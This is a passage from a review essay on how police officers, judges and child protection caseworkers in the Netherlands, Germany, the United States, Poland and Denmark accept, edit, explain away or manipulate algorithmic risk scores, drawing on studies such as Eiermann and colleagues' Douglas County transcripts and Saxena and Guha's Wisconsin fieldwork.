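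This difficulty seems to have been partly organisational, because the formula was a logistic regression, and a programmer can multiply each weight in it by the square's value and list the largest results. The list would have shown the officers whether past crimes or house prices had raised the number, though not what causes burglary. The officers and data scientists worked in different buildings and held joint meetings about twice a year. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist answered that the place really was a parking area.

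The intelligence officers began to edit the predictions. They reduced the time slots from an average of 28 to five and the locations from 56 to two, deleted predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as poor locks or possible suspects. Managers liked the shorter advice and gave the officers a regular place in their meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, although Waardenburg and colleagues note that burglars may have had other reasons to stop.

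Eventually the intelligence officers had a simpler tool built in Excel, based their advice on past police reports and stopped referring to CAS. They did not tell the managers, who usually followed the advice without asking where it came from. Someone who checked only whether managers accepted recommendations would have concluded that the algorithm had great influence, but the managers were following the officers. This is an example of the displacement that Brayne and Christin describe.

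### The same kind of software in Berlin and Amsterdam

The Dutch result depended on how the police organised their work. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) tested this more directly by comparing predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam. They used in-depth qualitative research to study how each force had rearranged its routines around the software. In Berlin they found an "algorithmic cage", in which the system strengthened control from above. In Amsterdam, which used CAS, they found an "algorithmic colleague" that left room for professional judgement. Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises the study in French.

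Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) examined Berlin's system, KrimPro, in more detail in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*. They argue that earlier computer systems improved organisations that already ran on fixed rules, whereas algorithms such as KrimPro automate work that used to depend on professional expertise. KrimPro shaped officers' assessments in advance and centralised control. Officers could still disagree with a prediction, but that meant disagreeing with a plan their superiors had already based on it.

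The comparison is good evidence that predictive software does not lead all police forces to work in the same way. It is weaker evidence about which feature of a police force matters most, because the two cities differ in many ways and each had developed its own system.

### Does the pattern still hold?

Research on judges published in 2026 is consistent with older studies. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that introducing scores has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that scores influenced sentences in Virginia, but that judges used them less over time. Because both papers draw on earlier studies, they show how researchers interpret the older evidence more than how judges behave today.

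About half the judges Pruss studied worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) used court data to examine decisions by magistrate judges and found that small, simple formulas could reproduce most of them. Some judges differed sharply from one another, so similar defendants received unequal treatment. The paper covered different judges and decisions from Pruss's, and a formula that predicts a ruling does not show how the judge reached it. Still, the formulas' success weakens the argument that judges must ignore scores because every case is unique.

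Less is settled about police, partly because the technology has changed. *Navigating No-Man's Land*, a report by the Dutch police's scientific advisory board, warns about the growing role of AI. The chair of its working group, quoted in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *AI in policing*, sees algorithms making decisions as well as assisting with police work. *The Digital Leviathan*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with police officers, examines POL-INTEL, a Danish platform that combines data from several databases. A search on such a platform may not produce a single recommendation for the officer to follow or override, so researchers would have to study which searches officers run and which results they believe.

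### Does high status explain the resistance?

Judges' high status is an obvious explanation for their resistance. One judge told Pruss at the start of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". The table compares the groups in this section with the Polish caseworkers, who had much lower status.

| Officials | Standing | Pressure to use the tool | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
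| Pennsylvania judges (Pruss) | High | Instruction without a penalty | Mostly never looked at it |
| US court professionals (Brayne and Christin) | High | Little | Ignored it or dragged their feet |
| US police officers (Brayne and Christin) | Lower, closely supervised | Direct | Dragged their feet or obscured data |
| Dutch intelligence officers (Waardenburg and colleagues) | Low | Assigned as their task | Edited the predictions, then replaced them |
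| Polish caseworkers | Low | Had to justify each override | Mostly accepted the profile, sometimes adjusted the answers |

Officials at every level found ways around the software, and the Dutch intelligence officers, who had little status, went furthest. Status seems to affect how openly officials resist more than whether they do. It doesn't explain why most of Pruss's judges reported complying with sentencing guidelines, which restrict them far more than a box on a form does. It also doesn't explain why some officials resist selectively. Under Kentucky's bail law, for example, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

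A better explanation in Pennsylvania is that judges found the tool unhelpful. Doubts about its accuracy usually came up only later in the interviews. Four of the judges strongly supported other risk assessments, but only one of them regularly consulted this one. Some worked in counties where probation officers already supplied a more detailed assessment. Organisations may also keep a tool despite doubts about its effectiveness. For *Beyond Effectiveness*, Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues (2020) interviewed representatives of three German state police forces, including Berlin's, who did not claim that their prediction programmes directly reduced crime but justified them in other ways.

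Judges could ignore the instrument because they faced no penalty, but that does not explain why they wanted to. In Brayne and Christin's comparison, police officers under pressure did not simply come to accept the software, and some of their resistance became harder to see. A penalty might affect judges similarly. A Pennsylvania judge who risked a reprimand might start ordering reports to satisfy the commission, and low-risk defendants would then wait longer in jail.

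Pruss prefers an organisational explanation: counties had different customs for presentence reports, years of compromise had left the instrument providing little information, and judges were poorly informed about it. This explanation fits the evidence best, and the contrast between Berlin and Amsterdam supports it. But "organisation" is so broad a term that it could explain almost any result after the fact. A fairer test would change one feature at a time. Several judges told Pruss that they would rather see the risk category, or how the instrument had calculated it. The commission could show this information in some counties and not in others, then compare how often judges ordered reports and what sentences they imposed.

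## Recorded meetings: child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado

Pruss had to rely on what judges remembered about a box on a form, but in Douglas County, a suburb of Denver, researchers could find out what officials said to each other when a risk score appeared on the screen. The county filmed meetings in which child protection staff decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The county had chosen at random which teams would see the score, so only some of the decisions involved one.

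### What the teams had to decide

Staff call each report a referral. They must either assign it to a caseworker for investigation or screen it out, which means taking no further action. In Colorado, RED teams (for "review, evaluate and direct") make many of these decisions. According to *A Guide to RED Team in Colorado*, a team has three to five members, including at least one supervisor. They must establish what abuse or neglect is alleged, whether the allegation meets the criteria for a response, and how soon a caseworker should act.

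The criteria are legally binding. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021), a federal summary of Colorado's rules, a county must assign a referral that contains a specific allegation of abuse or neglect as the law defines it, gives enough information to find the child, and concerns someone under 18. The state also lists permitted reasons for screening out a referral. One reason, in the version Solomon drafted for the state (*7.103.3 through 7.104.5 Assessment Rule Revisions*, 2017), is that the county has already assessed the same allegations.

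Neither list includes predicted risk, so a county must investigate a specific allegation of abuse even if the score is low, and a high score is not grounds for treating a vague complaint as an allegation. But the rules do require staff to look up a family's earlier contact with the authorities, which the score partly summarises.

Deciding whether an allegation met the legal definition took judgement. Reports often left out important details, or came from a parent in the middle of a custody dispute. The teams spent about twelve minutes on the average referral, with a range of one to forty minutes. They were not allowed to defer a decision, however little they knew.

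### What the score predicted and when the team saw it

The tool, called the Douglas County Decision Aide, estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Its developers describe it in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019). The model uses 460 predictors, most of them about family members' ages, earlier referrals and placements, and use of public benefits. Lasso regression, a statistical method, gives each predictor a weight and sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero. The model uses the number and roles of the people named in a referral, but no description of what happened to the child.

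The software converts the estimated chance into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the referrals in greater Denver, so an 8 is slightly below the middle. When the county filmed the meetings, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal within two years, and even children with a score of 20 had only a 35 per cent chance. Douglas County is wealthy and its families are typically at lower risk than families elsewhere in the region, so low scores are more common there.

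The developers had calculated scores for referrals from 2016 and early 2017, and found what they saw as a problem. The county had investigated 46 per cent of the children who would have scored 1, and only 0.3 per cent of those it investigated were placed outside the home within two years. It had screened out more than 40 per cent of the children who would have scored 20, and 27 per cent of those were later referred again and placed. Vaithianathan and colleagues say the county investigated too many of the first group and screened out too many of the second. The second finding is a good reason for concern, but the first is weaker evidence of a mistake. If a teacher reports that a parent has just injured a child, the county may have to investigate even if the family has no history.

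In a four-week trial before the formal launch, teams saw the score at the start of the discussion in some weeks and after a preliminary decision in others. Showing it first might have saved time and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing view. But staff worried that a team that saw a high score first would assign the case without further thought. The county decided to reveal the score only after the team had reached a decision, which the team could then change. Green mentions the same order as a possible safeguard against deference. But people who have just agreed on a decision in front of their colleagues may be inclined to defend it.

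### Scores that teams welcomed, ignored or explained away

When the score supported the decision, the team acknowledged it and moved on. Caseworkers said that a low score "sounds about right" or that the combination "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's decision.

This resembles selective adherence, or following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. But the teams had already decided, so they were using the score more to reassure themselves than to guide their decision. That reassurance sometimes had little basis. When a referral scored only 1 and the team had expected more, a caseworker suggested that the family probably had no history for the model to use. The same explanation would apply equally to a low score that the team had expected, but nobody raised it in those cases.

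Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the caseworkers because teams had to decide whether or not to investigate, and these scores seemed to favor neither option. One team that could not decide looked to the score for help and got an 8, which a member said was "probably about how we're feeling". Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and a third called middle scores "useless".

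The score of 8 was more informative than the team thought, because it meant a chance of removal below 5 per cent. The screen displayed the percentage for each score, but the caseworkers in the transcripts discussed only the number from 1 to 20. They seem to have read the scale as if 10 meant an even chance. Even with the percentage, they would still have had to decide whether the allegation met the legal definition.

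Middle scores also make it difficult to calculate an override rate. The tool has no cut-off above which it recommends an investigation, so a researcher would have to choose one. With a cut-off of 10, a team that screened out a referral that scored 12 would count as overriding the tool, although its members thought they had received no advice from it.

Caseworkers discussed the score most when it differed from what they expected. Sometimes they guessed the number before opening it. If the result surprised them, they usually looked for a fault in the tool, and they gave three kinds of explanation:

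- **Too much history.** A team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them. Caseworkers also thought that a score could miss a recent crisis, such as a divorce that had led a parent to drink.
- **Too much weight on one risk factor.** One referral alleged that the parents abused alcohol but also mentioned that they had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was high "probably because of the alcohol".
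- **Missing context.** Another child with a score of 19 was the subject of a report of suspected neglect. A caseworker argued that he had food and soap, and had eventually got home from school that day. The team screened the referral out.

Some of these explanations were sound. The county had told staff in training that the score did not reflect the current allegation, so a caseworker who knew of a fresh injury had relevant information that the model lacked. Caseworkers could also judge whether the person who made the report was trustworthy and whether the family already had help.

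Other explanations rested on guesses about the model. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use those records. The teams looked them up on another system and seem to have confused the two systems. A team could therefore have a good reason to screen out a referral and still be wrong about why the score was high. In the terms of the Dutch authority's draft on meaningful human intervention, these caseworkers had the authority to go against the algorithm's result and had information it lacked, but they had a poor understanding of how it worked.

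### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, which scored 16, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked crucial information. A caseworker who was still "on the fence" pointed to the child's lacerations. A colleague replied that scratching could have caused them, but according to the report, nobody could rule out abuse, and the team changed its decision.

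The other referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had planned to screen it out because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team wrote to the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed combining the two referrals in one investigation.

Each score prompted the team to look again at facts it already had, but gave it no new facts about the alleged abuse. The discussion that followed was about injuries or about who would speak to the family. Colorado's rules require a team to document its discussion and justify its decision. If the scribe had recorded only the lacerations, the justification would have been proper, but a later reader could not have known that the score had prompted it.

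The significance of the two changes depends on the denominator. In an invented example, 100 referrals have scores, and in ten of them a high score appears after the team has decided to screen out. Two changes would be 2 per cent of all scored referrals but 20 per cent of the ten in which a high score gave the team a reason to reconsider. This difference matters in a county where high scores are relatively uncommon.

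Staff had expected the tool to affect them more than it did. About three months before the launch, they worked through recent referrals in mock meetings, and they strongly agreed afterwards that the scores helped them to consider family history and think more critically. Several times, team members described how they would have thought differently without the score. The scores may have changed their thinking, but the later recordings suggest that they seldom changed a decision.

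### How rules and supervisors entered the discussion

The second changed decision illustrates the effect of state regulations that allowed caseworkers to deal with a new concern as part of an ongoing assessment instead of opening another one. In four cases, teams defended screening out by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. Because a family with an open case is likely to have the kind of history that raises a score, the open case could both push the score up and give the team a lawful reason not to open a new investigation.

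The threshold for investigation had a similar effect. Caseworkers did not consider a parent's regular drinking alone enough to investigate, but a child's statement that the parent drove her while drunk would be different, because it connected the drinking to a danger. The model had no access to that statement. In both situations the team and the tool assessed different things, so a disagreement did not mean that either was wrong.

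Supervisors gave the score some influence that the legal criteria did not. In one discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to screen out a referral "because of the score". Their worry was reasonable, because the county planned for the intake manager and an administrator to share the review of high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to screen out. It planned only a periodic look back at low-scoring referrals that a team had assigned. A team could therefore have reduced its chance of being questioned by assigning a high-scoring referral. This could have created pressure similar to that which discouraged Polish caseworkers from changing profiles, but the Colorado teams usually kept to their decisions. Unlike the Polish caseworkers, they decided as a group that already included a supervisor.

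### What the regression can show about influence

Eiermann and colleagues reasoned that if teams explained scores away and kept their original decisions, scores and decisions should show no clear association. They tested this with a logistic regression, which gave a slope of −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). On this estimate, each extra point on the score multiplies the odds of assignment by about 0.98, which is almost no change. The odds are the chance that the team assigns a referral divided by the chance that it screens it out. The p-value means that a slope at least this far from zero would be common if scores and decisions were unrelated.

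The regression found no association, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate one. A 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the rounded figures, runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. If teams assigned half of the referrals with the lowest score, 1, this interval would be consistent with their assigning anywhere from about 13 to 75 per cent of those with the highest score, 20.

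A more precise estimate would still not measure the score's influence. Teams and the model both used the family's history, so high-scoring referrals might have led to more investigations even if nobody had looked at the score. The score could also have influenced decisions without being associated with them. If teams at first screened out many high-scoring children because their families already had open cases, and the scores then persuaded them to assign a few, the two effects could cancel out and leave a slope near zero. Both changes that Eiermann and colleagues found were also from screening out to taking action.

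The transcripts are better evidence that the scores had little influence, because they show what a team had decided before it saw the score and what it did afterwards. One caseworker said of a surprising score that "it doesn't really actually change my mind". But comparing first and final decisions misses any effect of knowing that a score is coming. A team that expects a high score may discuss the family differently from the start. Researchers can detect this only by comparing teams with and without the score, as a randomised trial in the same county did.

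### Cameras, training and a single county

The caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. "Yes, this is why they're watching us," one said. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that caseworkers censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about personal interests and did not know what questions the researchers would ask. Still, knowing they were being recorded could easily have prompted teams to open the score at the right time, so the finding that teams closely followed the protocol is less secure than the finding that they argued with surprising scores. The researchers also could not track individual caseworkers across meetings, so a few outspoken sceptics might account for many of the remarks.

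Eiermann and colleagues have published their analysis code and coding procedures, but other researchers cannot check how they interpreted the conversations because the county's data agreement forbids sharing the transcripts and requires that they eventually be destroyed. The analysis also lacks 11 of the 52 filmed meetings because the recordings were not saved properly.

Staff had three hours of training, which covered mostly policy and practice and left out the technical details. Some admitted that they had not read the materials, and others did not know which records the model used. More training might have corrected their mistakes about criminal records and middle scores. It would not necessarily have made them follow the tool more often, since they had learned in training that the score left out the current allegation, which was their best argument against it.

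The recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction in February 2019, when caseworkers were still getting used to it. Eiermann and colleagues saw no open resistance of the kind that Brayne and Christin found among police and court staff. They suggest that it may have been too early for resistance, or that caseworkers were less able to resist because their positions are less secure than those of judges. The developers have since updated the model, and the teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic. The rules for the meetings have also been under revision. Connell (2023), in *Review, Evaluate, Direct (RED) Teams*, proposed letting counties hold meetings less often because they took more than 6,000 staff hours a month across the state.

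Results elsewhere may differ for reasons that have little to do with caseworkers' views of algorithms. In Northampton County, supervisors received a score alongside the case records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Douglas County's teams had to decide before they saw the score. The transcripts cannot separate the effect of that order from the effect of the caseworkers' own doubts, but the county could test it by showing some teams the score before they decide and others after, and recording both groups' meetings.

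## Interviews and workshops: how caseworkers explain what they do

The Douglas County recordings capture what caseworkers said to each other about a score, but no researcher was there to ask follow-up questions. In interviews and workshops, officials can explain why they distrust a recommendation, what they fear will happen if they depart from it, and how they work around a system when they cannot use its result. Much of this never appears in case files, and officials would not say some of it in front of a manager.

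Interviews are poor evidence of how often anything happens. An official who says "we change the scores all the time" may be remembering a few striking cases. An official's stated reason may also not be the real one, because people tend to make their decisions sound sensible and may not know what influenced them. The most informative interview studies therefore also observe officials at work.

### The Allegheny tool and its default decisions

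Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone phones the child protection hotline, a call screener takes the report, looks up records on the people involved, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then makes the final decision. The tool supports decisions on "general protective services" reports, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Pennsylvania law lets the county decide whether to investigate these reports. They made up 79 per cent of reports in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

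The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. It predicted removal from home and a further report to the county, but they later dropped the second prediction because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this more loosely as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm", although a child can come to harm without any official finding out.

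The county has attached default decisions to the scores at both ends of the scale. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out the rules as they stood in April 2024:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the call screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are 7 or older, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the default is not to investigate.
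- In all other cases the screener sees the score and the software sets no default.

Supervisors can override either default, and the department reports that they regularly do. The caseworkers who investigate never see the score.

An earlier version of the protocol labelled scores of 18 and above "mandatory", although according to the department's 2019 summary the label did not oblige anyone to investigate. Neither the statute nor, strictly, the county's own policy required an investigation because of such a score. But a call screener who read the word on a screen could easily have thought that one was required.

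### How call screeners worked out what the tool did

About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They also watched all nine screeners and two of the supervisors at work, and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions. During these visits, the screeners made seven recommendations with the tool and the supervisors made 14 decisions.

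Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked. The county publishes technical documentation for outsiders but deliberately told its own staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. The staff investigated for themselves. They bet on the score before running the tool, and they compared the scores it gave with and without a particular relative. When a score surprised them, they discussed it across their desks, although the protocol assigned only one screener and one supervisor to each report.

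In this way they came to believe, largely correctly, that earlier reports and younger children raised the score. They also believed that it rose with the number of people in a report. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered it. Some thought that a family's welfare benefits counted, although the developers had removed those records in 2018. One call screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then added allegations of neglect and drug use to a case and saw the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

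Secrecy did not entirely prevent the input adjustment that the county feared. In a mild case, one participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if doing so would raise the score unfairly. Most of the tool's data came straight from administrative records, which probably limited such adjustment more than secrecy did.

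The secrecy made staff trust the tool less. One call screener compared using it to "religious faith", and another thought they would pay more attention to the score if they knew what went into it. That screener may be right, but people's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence.

### Disagreeing with the score and going along with it

Call screeners and supervisors said they decided mainly on the details of the allegation and the family's circumstances. In one case they attributed a high score to a father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the tool. In another, they chose to investigate despite a low score because of a visiting relative the tool had no information about. They were wary of separated parents who repeatedly reported each other, since each report could raise the next score. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare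 Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as having "nothing to do with what's going on today". The researchers also saw call screeners reason this way about live cases, which supports these accounts.

Staff did not always act on such reasons. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Staff did not know whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, but felt they had exceeded it in some months. Some admitted going along with the tool against their own judgement. One participant described helping call screeners who asked whether they had to assign a high-scoring case with no safety concern, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

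Staff also had to explain each override in writing. The designers had wanted this step to make staff stop and think, and to collect reports of faulty scores. Staff found it tedious, and some who had criticised a score received a reply explaining why the score was right. Several gave up commenting. They also believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

These officials saw a good reason to depart from the recommendation but followed it anyway, so automation bias does not describe what they did. Their case records would look the same if they had agreed with the recommendation.

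Supervisors also faced pressure not to investigate. Caseworkers complained when they had to investigate reports that seemed trivial, and supervisors found it hard to explain a decision based on a score that the caseworker could not see. The researchers watched one supervisor decide against investigating a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers. A call screener guessed that following the tool every time would require at least 50 per cent more caseworkers, which suggests that staff were considering the agency's capacity as well as the child in each case.

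Several participants said the score never changed their decisions, but the researchers watched one of them switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the protocol. This was one of only a handful of observed recommendations, so it cannot show how common such changes were, but it is a good reason to doubt officials who report that a tool has no effect on them.

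Others said the score had some influence on them. All four supervisors and some of the call screeners used it when they were unsure, and one call screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Another thought it could correct a personal bias, such as seeing danger to a child in a dirty house that might mostly reflect a difference in values. But staff generally disregarded mid-range scores, as Eiermann and colleagues also found in Douglas County, so the score was of little use in some of the cases where they most wanted help.

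### Removal within two years or safety today

Many of the Allegheny staff thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One call screener said that the chance of removal within two years had "very little to do with immediate safety". Another pointed out that the county's own involvement raised this chance, because only the county could remove the child. The tool was also supposed to find overlooked families, but a family that the county investigated at every report because of its high score was not overlooked.

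In 2018 a deputy director attributed this focus on the immediate allegation to a lack of trust in the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that explanation incomplete. Some staff would have objected even to a perfectly accurate prediction, because they did not think long-term risk should decide whether the county investigates today. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how.

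The designers chose the two-year prediction because it differed from what staff already assessed. This was reasonable, since a call screener can hear what a teacher reports but has no time to read every record about a family. But if the score is 19 and the only allegation is that a fifteen-year-old has been missing school, the screener has answers to two different questions. Training in statistics cannot settle which matters more. The county has to decide that, and it has done so only by default, through the high-risk protocol.

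In Allegheny the dispute was about the staff's role, because the law left the county free to choose which of these reports to investigate. Elsewhere, staff can also object on legal grounds. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (2023), Farley, Loper and colleagues conducted 26 interviews in two American county agencies, then discussed their findings with 39 people in focus groups. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of information and accountability, but staff also reported that its output did not fit the content of reports or the requirements of the statute. In Colorado, for example, agencies must assign specific allegations whatever the score, so a score can conflict with the law. An agency can settle a disagreement about priorities through its own policy, but it cannot instruct staff to follow a score where the law sets other criteria.

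The Allegheny department drew a more favourable conclusion from the same interviews. In its 2024 review, the department acknowledged that some staff felt pressure to agree, but concluded that the county had used the tool prudently and "without overriding human participation". It attributed much of the criticism to a gap between how people perceived the tool and what it did. Even if statistical studies show that decisions improved on average, staff may still have felt unable to disagree in particular cases. The department's conclusion about human participation is too strong if some officials followed a recommendation they believed to be wrong.

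### Repair work in Wisconsin

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes an agency where caseworkers supplied most of the data for its algorithms, whereas Allegheny's call screeners had few ways to change a score. The agency is a private non-profit that handles child welfare cases for the state of Wisconsin once investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect, and the state requires it to use certain algorithms. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff.

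Staff there used several algorithms during a case. One tracked federal targets, such as how stable a child's placement was, and another assessed the risk of sex trafficking. The most troublesome was CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). It began as a 104-item questionnaire to help professionals discuss a child's needs and plan care. The state later used the answers to calculate which mental health services a child should receive, which of five levels of foster care the child needed, and how much to pay the foster parents. Caseworkers complete the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and again every six months.

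Because payment was linked to need, foster parents stood to lose money when a child improved. In an invented example, a foster mother takes a boy to therapy every week, and after six months he has stopped getting into fights. A new assessment would record fewer needs and lower her payment. If the caseworker fears that she will then give up the placement, the easiest solution is to leave the old answers on the assessment unchanged.

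The caseworkers and supervisors described several reasons for changing scores:

- **A need they could foresee.** CANS covered only the previous 30 days. One child became severely ill around the same holiday every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to care for the child. Staff raised the scores in advance.
- **Keeping a foster home.** The basic payment was low and good homes were scarce, so caseworkers exaggerated needs to increase it. Some foster parents also demanded the amount they had received for a previous child.
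- **A shortage of places.** When CANS recommended a residential centre and none had room, staff changed the scores to fit the place that was available, even if it was poorly equipped for the child.

Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra work staff do to restore a process that an algorithm has disrupted. Experienced caseworkers taught newcomers how to do it without attracting attention. A programme director defended the practice, saying "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm" and comparing CANS to any other policy that staff have to interpret.

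Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. Recording a need that returns every winter arguably describes the child better than the 30-day rule allows. Exaggerating a child's illness to raise a payment puts a false statement in the record, even if the payment is too low. The two kinds of change look the same in the data. Exaggeration can also harm children. Staff reported that some were sent to therapy they did not need because their scores had been inflated, which cost an underfunded system more money. A model later trained on these records would partly reflect the shortage of foster homes.

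Most of the 20 interviewees were experienced supervisors or consultants, so the study relies heavily on senior staff to explain why junior colleagues change scores. Only two were case managers, who work directly with families and handle about 20 cases each on average. The foster parents whom staff accused of running their homes "like a business" had no chance to respond.

### The tool that staff found useful

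The same agency had developed another tool, 7ei (Seven Essential Ingredients), for its own use because managers worried that only some teams were applying its approach to childhood trauma. With 7ei, a team discusses a case under seven headings, such as the child's relationships, what triggers the child's distress and how much support the carers have. The team scores each heading, and supervisors track the scores over time. A drop in any score leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. The tool does not make predictions or set payments.

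Staff liked 7ei because it followed the way they had learned to think about children. One supervisor said the conversations were the most useful part, because a problem under one heading often helped explain another. The agency trained one person in each team to do the scoring, so everyone else could concentrate on the discussion. It also paid for continuing training and expert supervision, and set aside time for special meetings.

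The popularity of 7ei is therefore weak evidence that simple tools are better. Along with the scores, caseworkers with heavy caseloads received time, training and advice from senior colleagues, and they might have welcomed that support without any tool. Saxena and Guha report better outcomes for some families but had no comparison group. Staff also found 7ei of little use when the law or another institution controlled the result. Even if a family completed every programme the team recommended, the district attorney's office might still oppose the children's return because of a parent's criminal record.

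The contrast with CANS also complicates the demand for transparency, because caseworkers could see every item in CANS and this made it easier to manipulate. They accepted 7ei because they agreed with its purpose, and they had little reason to falsify a score that was mainly meant to start a conversation.

### Danish caseworkers and the score as an argument

Danish caseworkers saw persuading other people as another use for algorithms. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop in 2019 with about 35 caseworkers from different public services to ask when AI could support or replace caseworkers' decisions and when it should do neither. The researchers then interviewed five caseworkers who specialised in finding people work. Denmark's employment agency had already introduced a prediction of who would become long-term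 unemployed, but caseworkers struggled to understand it and could not see its value.

They thought AI would be valuable when it strengthened their position, whether in asking managers for extra resources or in justifying a particular programme to a jobseeker. An adviser who wants an expensive course for a client might show a manager a high risk score but have no reason to mention a low one. This would be close to selective adherence, except that the adviser would be using the score to convince someone else.

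The finding fits the enablement thesis. Some Allegheny staff wanted something similar when they asked for help justifying their decisions to the caseworkers who had to investigate. The risk is greater when an official cites a score to a claimant, who cannot easily argue with it. A caseworker might end a discussion about a programme by pointing to a number, even though administrative law requires them to listen.

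Flügge and colleagues also stress how much casework is shared. A caseworker relies on colleagues' notes, doctors' reports and letters from unions, and asks others for advice when stuck on a case. But the computer system records the decision as one person's work. A tool designed for a lone user may not account for the conversations in which officials decide what to do, like those across the desks in Allegheny.

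The researchers organised the workshop with the Danish Association of Social Workers, which represents many caseworkers, and did not ask participants to distinguish between types of AI. The discussion is better evidence of what caseworkers wanted from a future system than of how they would use it.

### What managers think frontline staff fear

Managers have their own explanations for caseworkers' doubts. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people at three American public agencies. Six were agency leaders, six worked in research and development, two led frontline teams, and only two were frontline workers.

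The leaders and developers tended to think that frontline staff did not understand AI, had learned about it from the media and feared it would replace them. They tried to "convince" staff of its benefits and were frustrated when this failed. One developer said that "no matter how much we voice that, that concern is present".

The frontline workers worried about the work the tool would create. Somebody had to enter the data consistently, and one worker resented hearing that staff only needed to "push a button". The workers wanted a say in what the model should predict and whether staff could depart from its predictions, but developers usually consulted them only after settling these questions. A worker said that colleagues in one pilot ran the tool without really evaluating it. The worker thought they might have been short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted, or afraid of insulting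 the developers. The developers could easily have mistaken this symbolic compliance for a successful test.

Managers disagreed. One agency never introduced a risk score for child protection because a director, whose own family had once come to the attention of child services, doubted it would have helped a teenage parent from a minority. The manager who told this story believed the model would have rated the family as low risk. A member of a research team complained that agencies chose to predict outcomes that mattered to them and not to the people they served.

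Two frontline workers cannot represent three agencies, let alone a profession, but the 2022 interviews in Allegheny had similar findings. The main themes there were missing context, poor information about the tool, pressure to agree with it and the choice of what it predicted. Fear of losing one's job was not among them. Managers were right that staff often misunderstood algorithms, but the Allegheny agency had deliberately withheld details about its tool, so it could not fairly treat the misunderstanding as resistance to technology.

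### What the explanations depend on

Pressure to agree with the algorithm seems to depend more on office procedures than on the country or the type of model. Caseworkers described it in both Poland and Allegheny, although one system was a points score and the other a statistical model with hundreds of variables. In both places, overriding a recommendation took extra writing and managers could see who had done it. Researchers heard much less about this pressure in the Norwegian welfare offices, where staff could ignore a suggestion without giving a reason.

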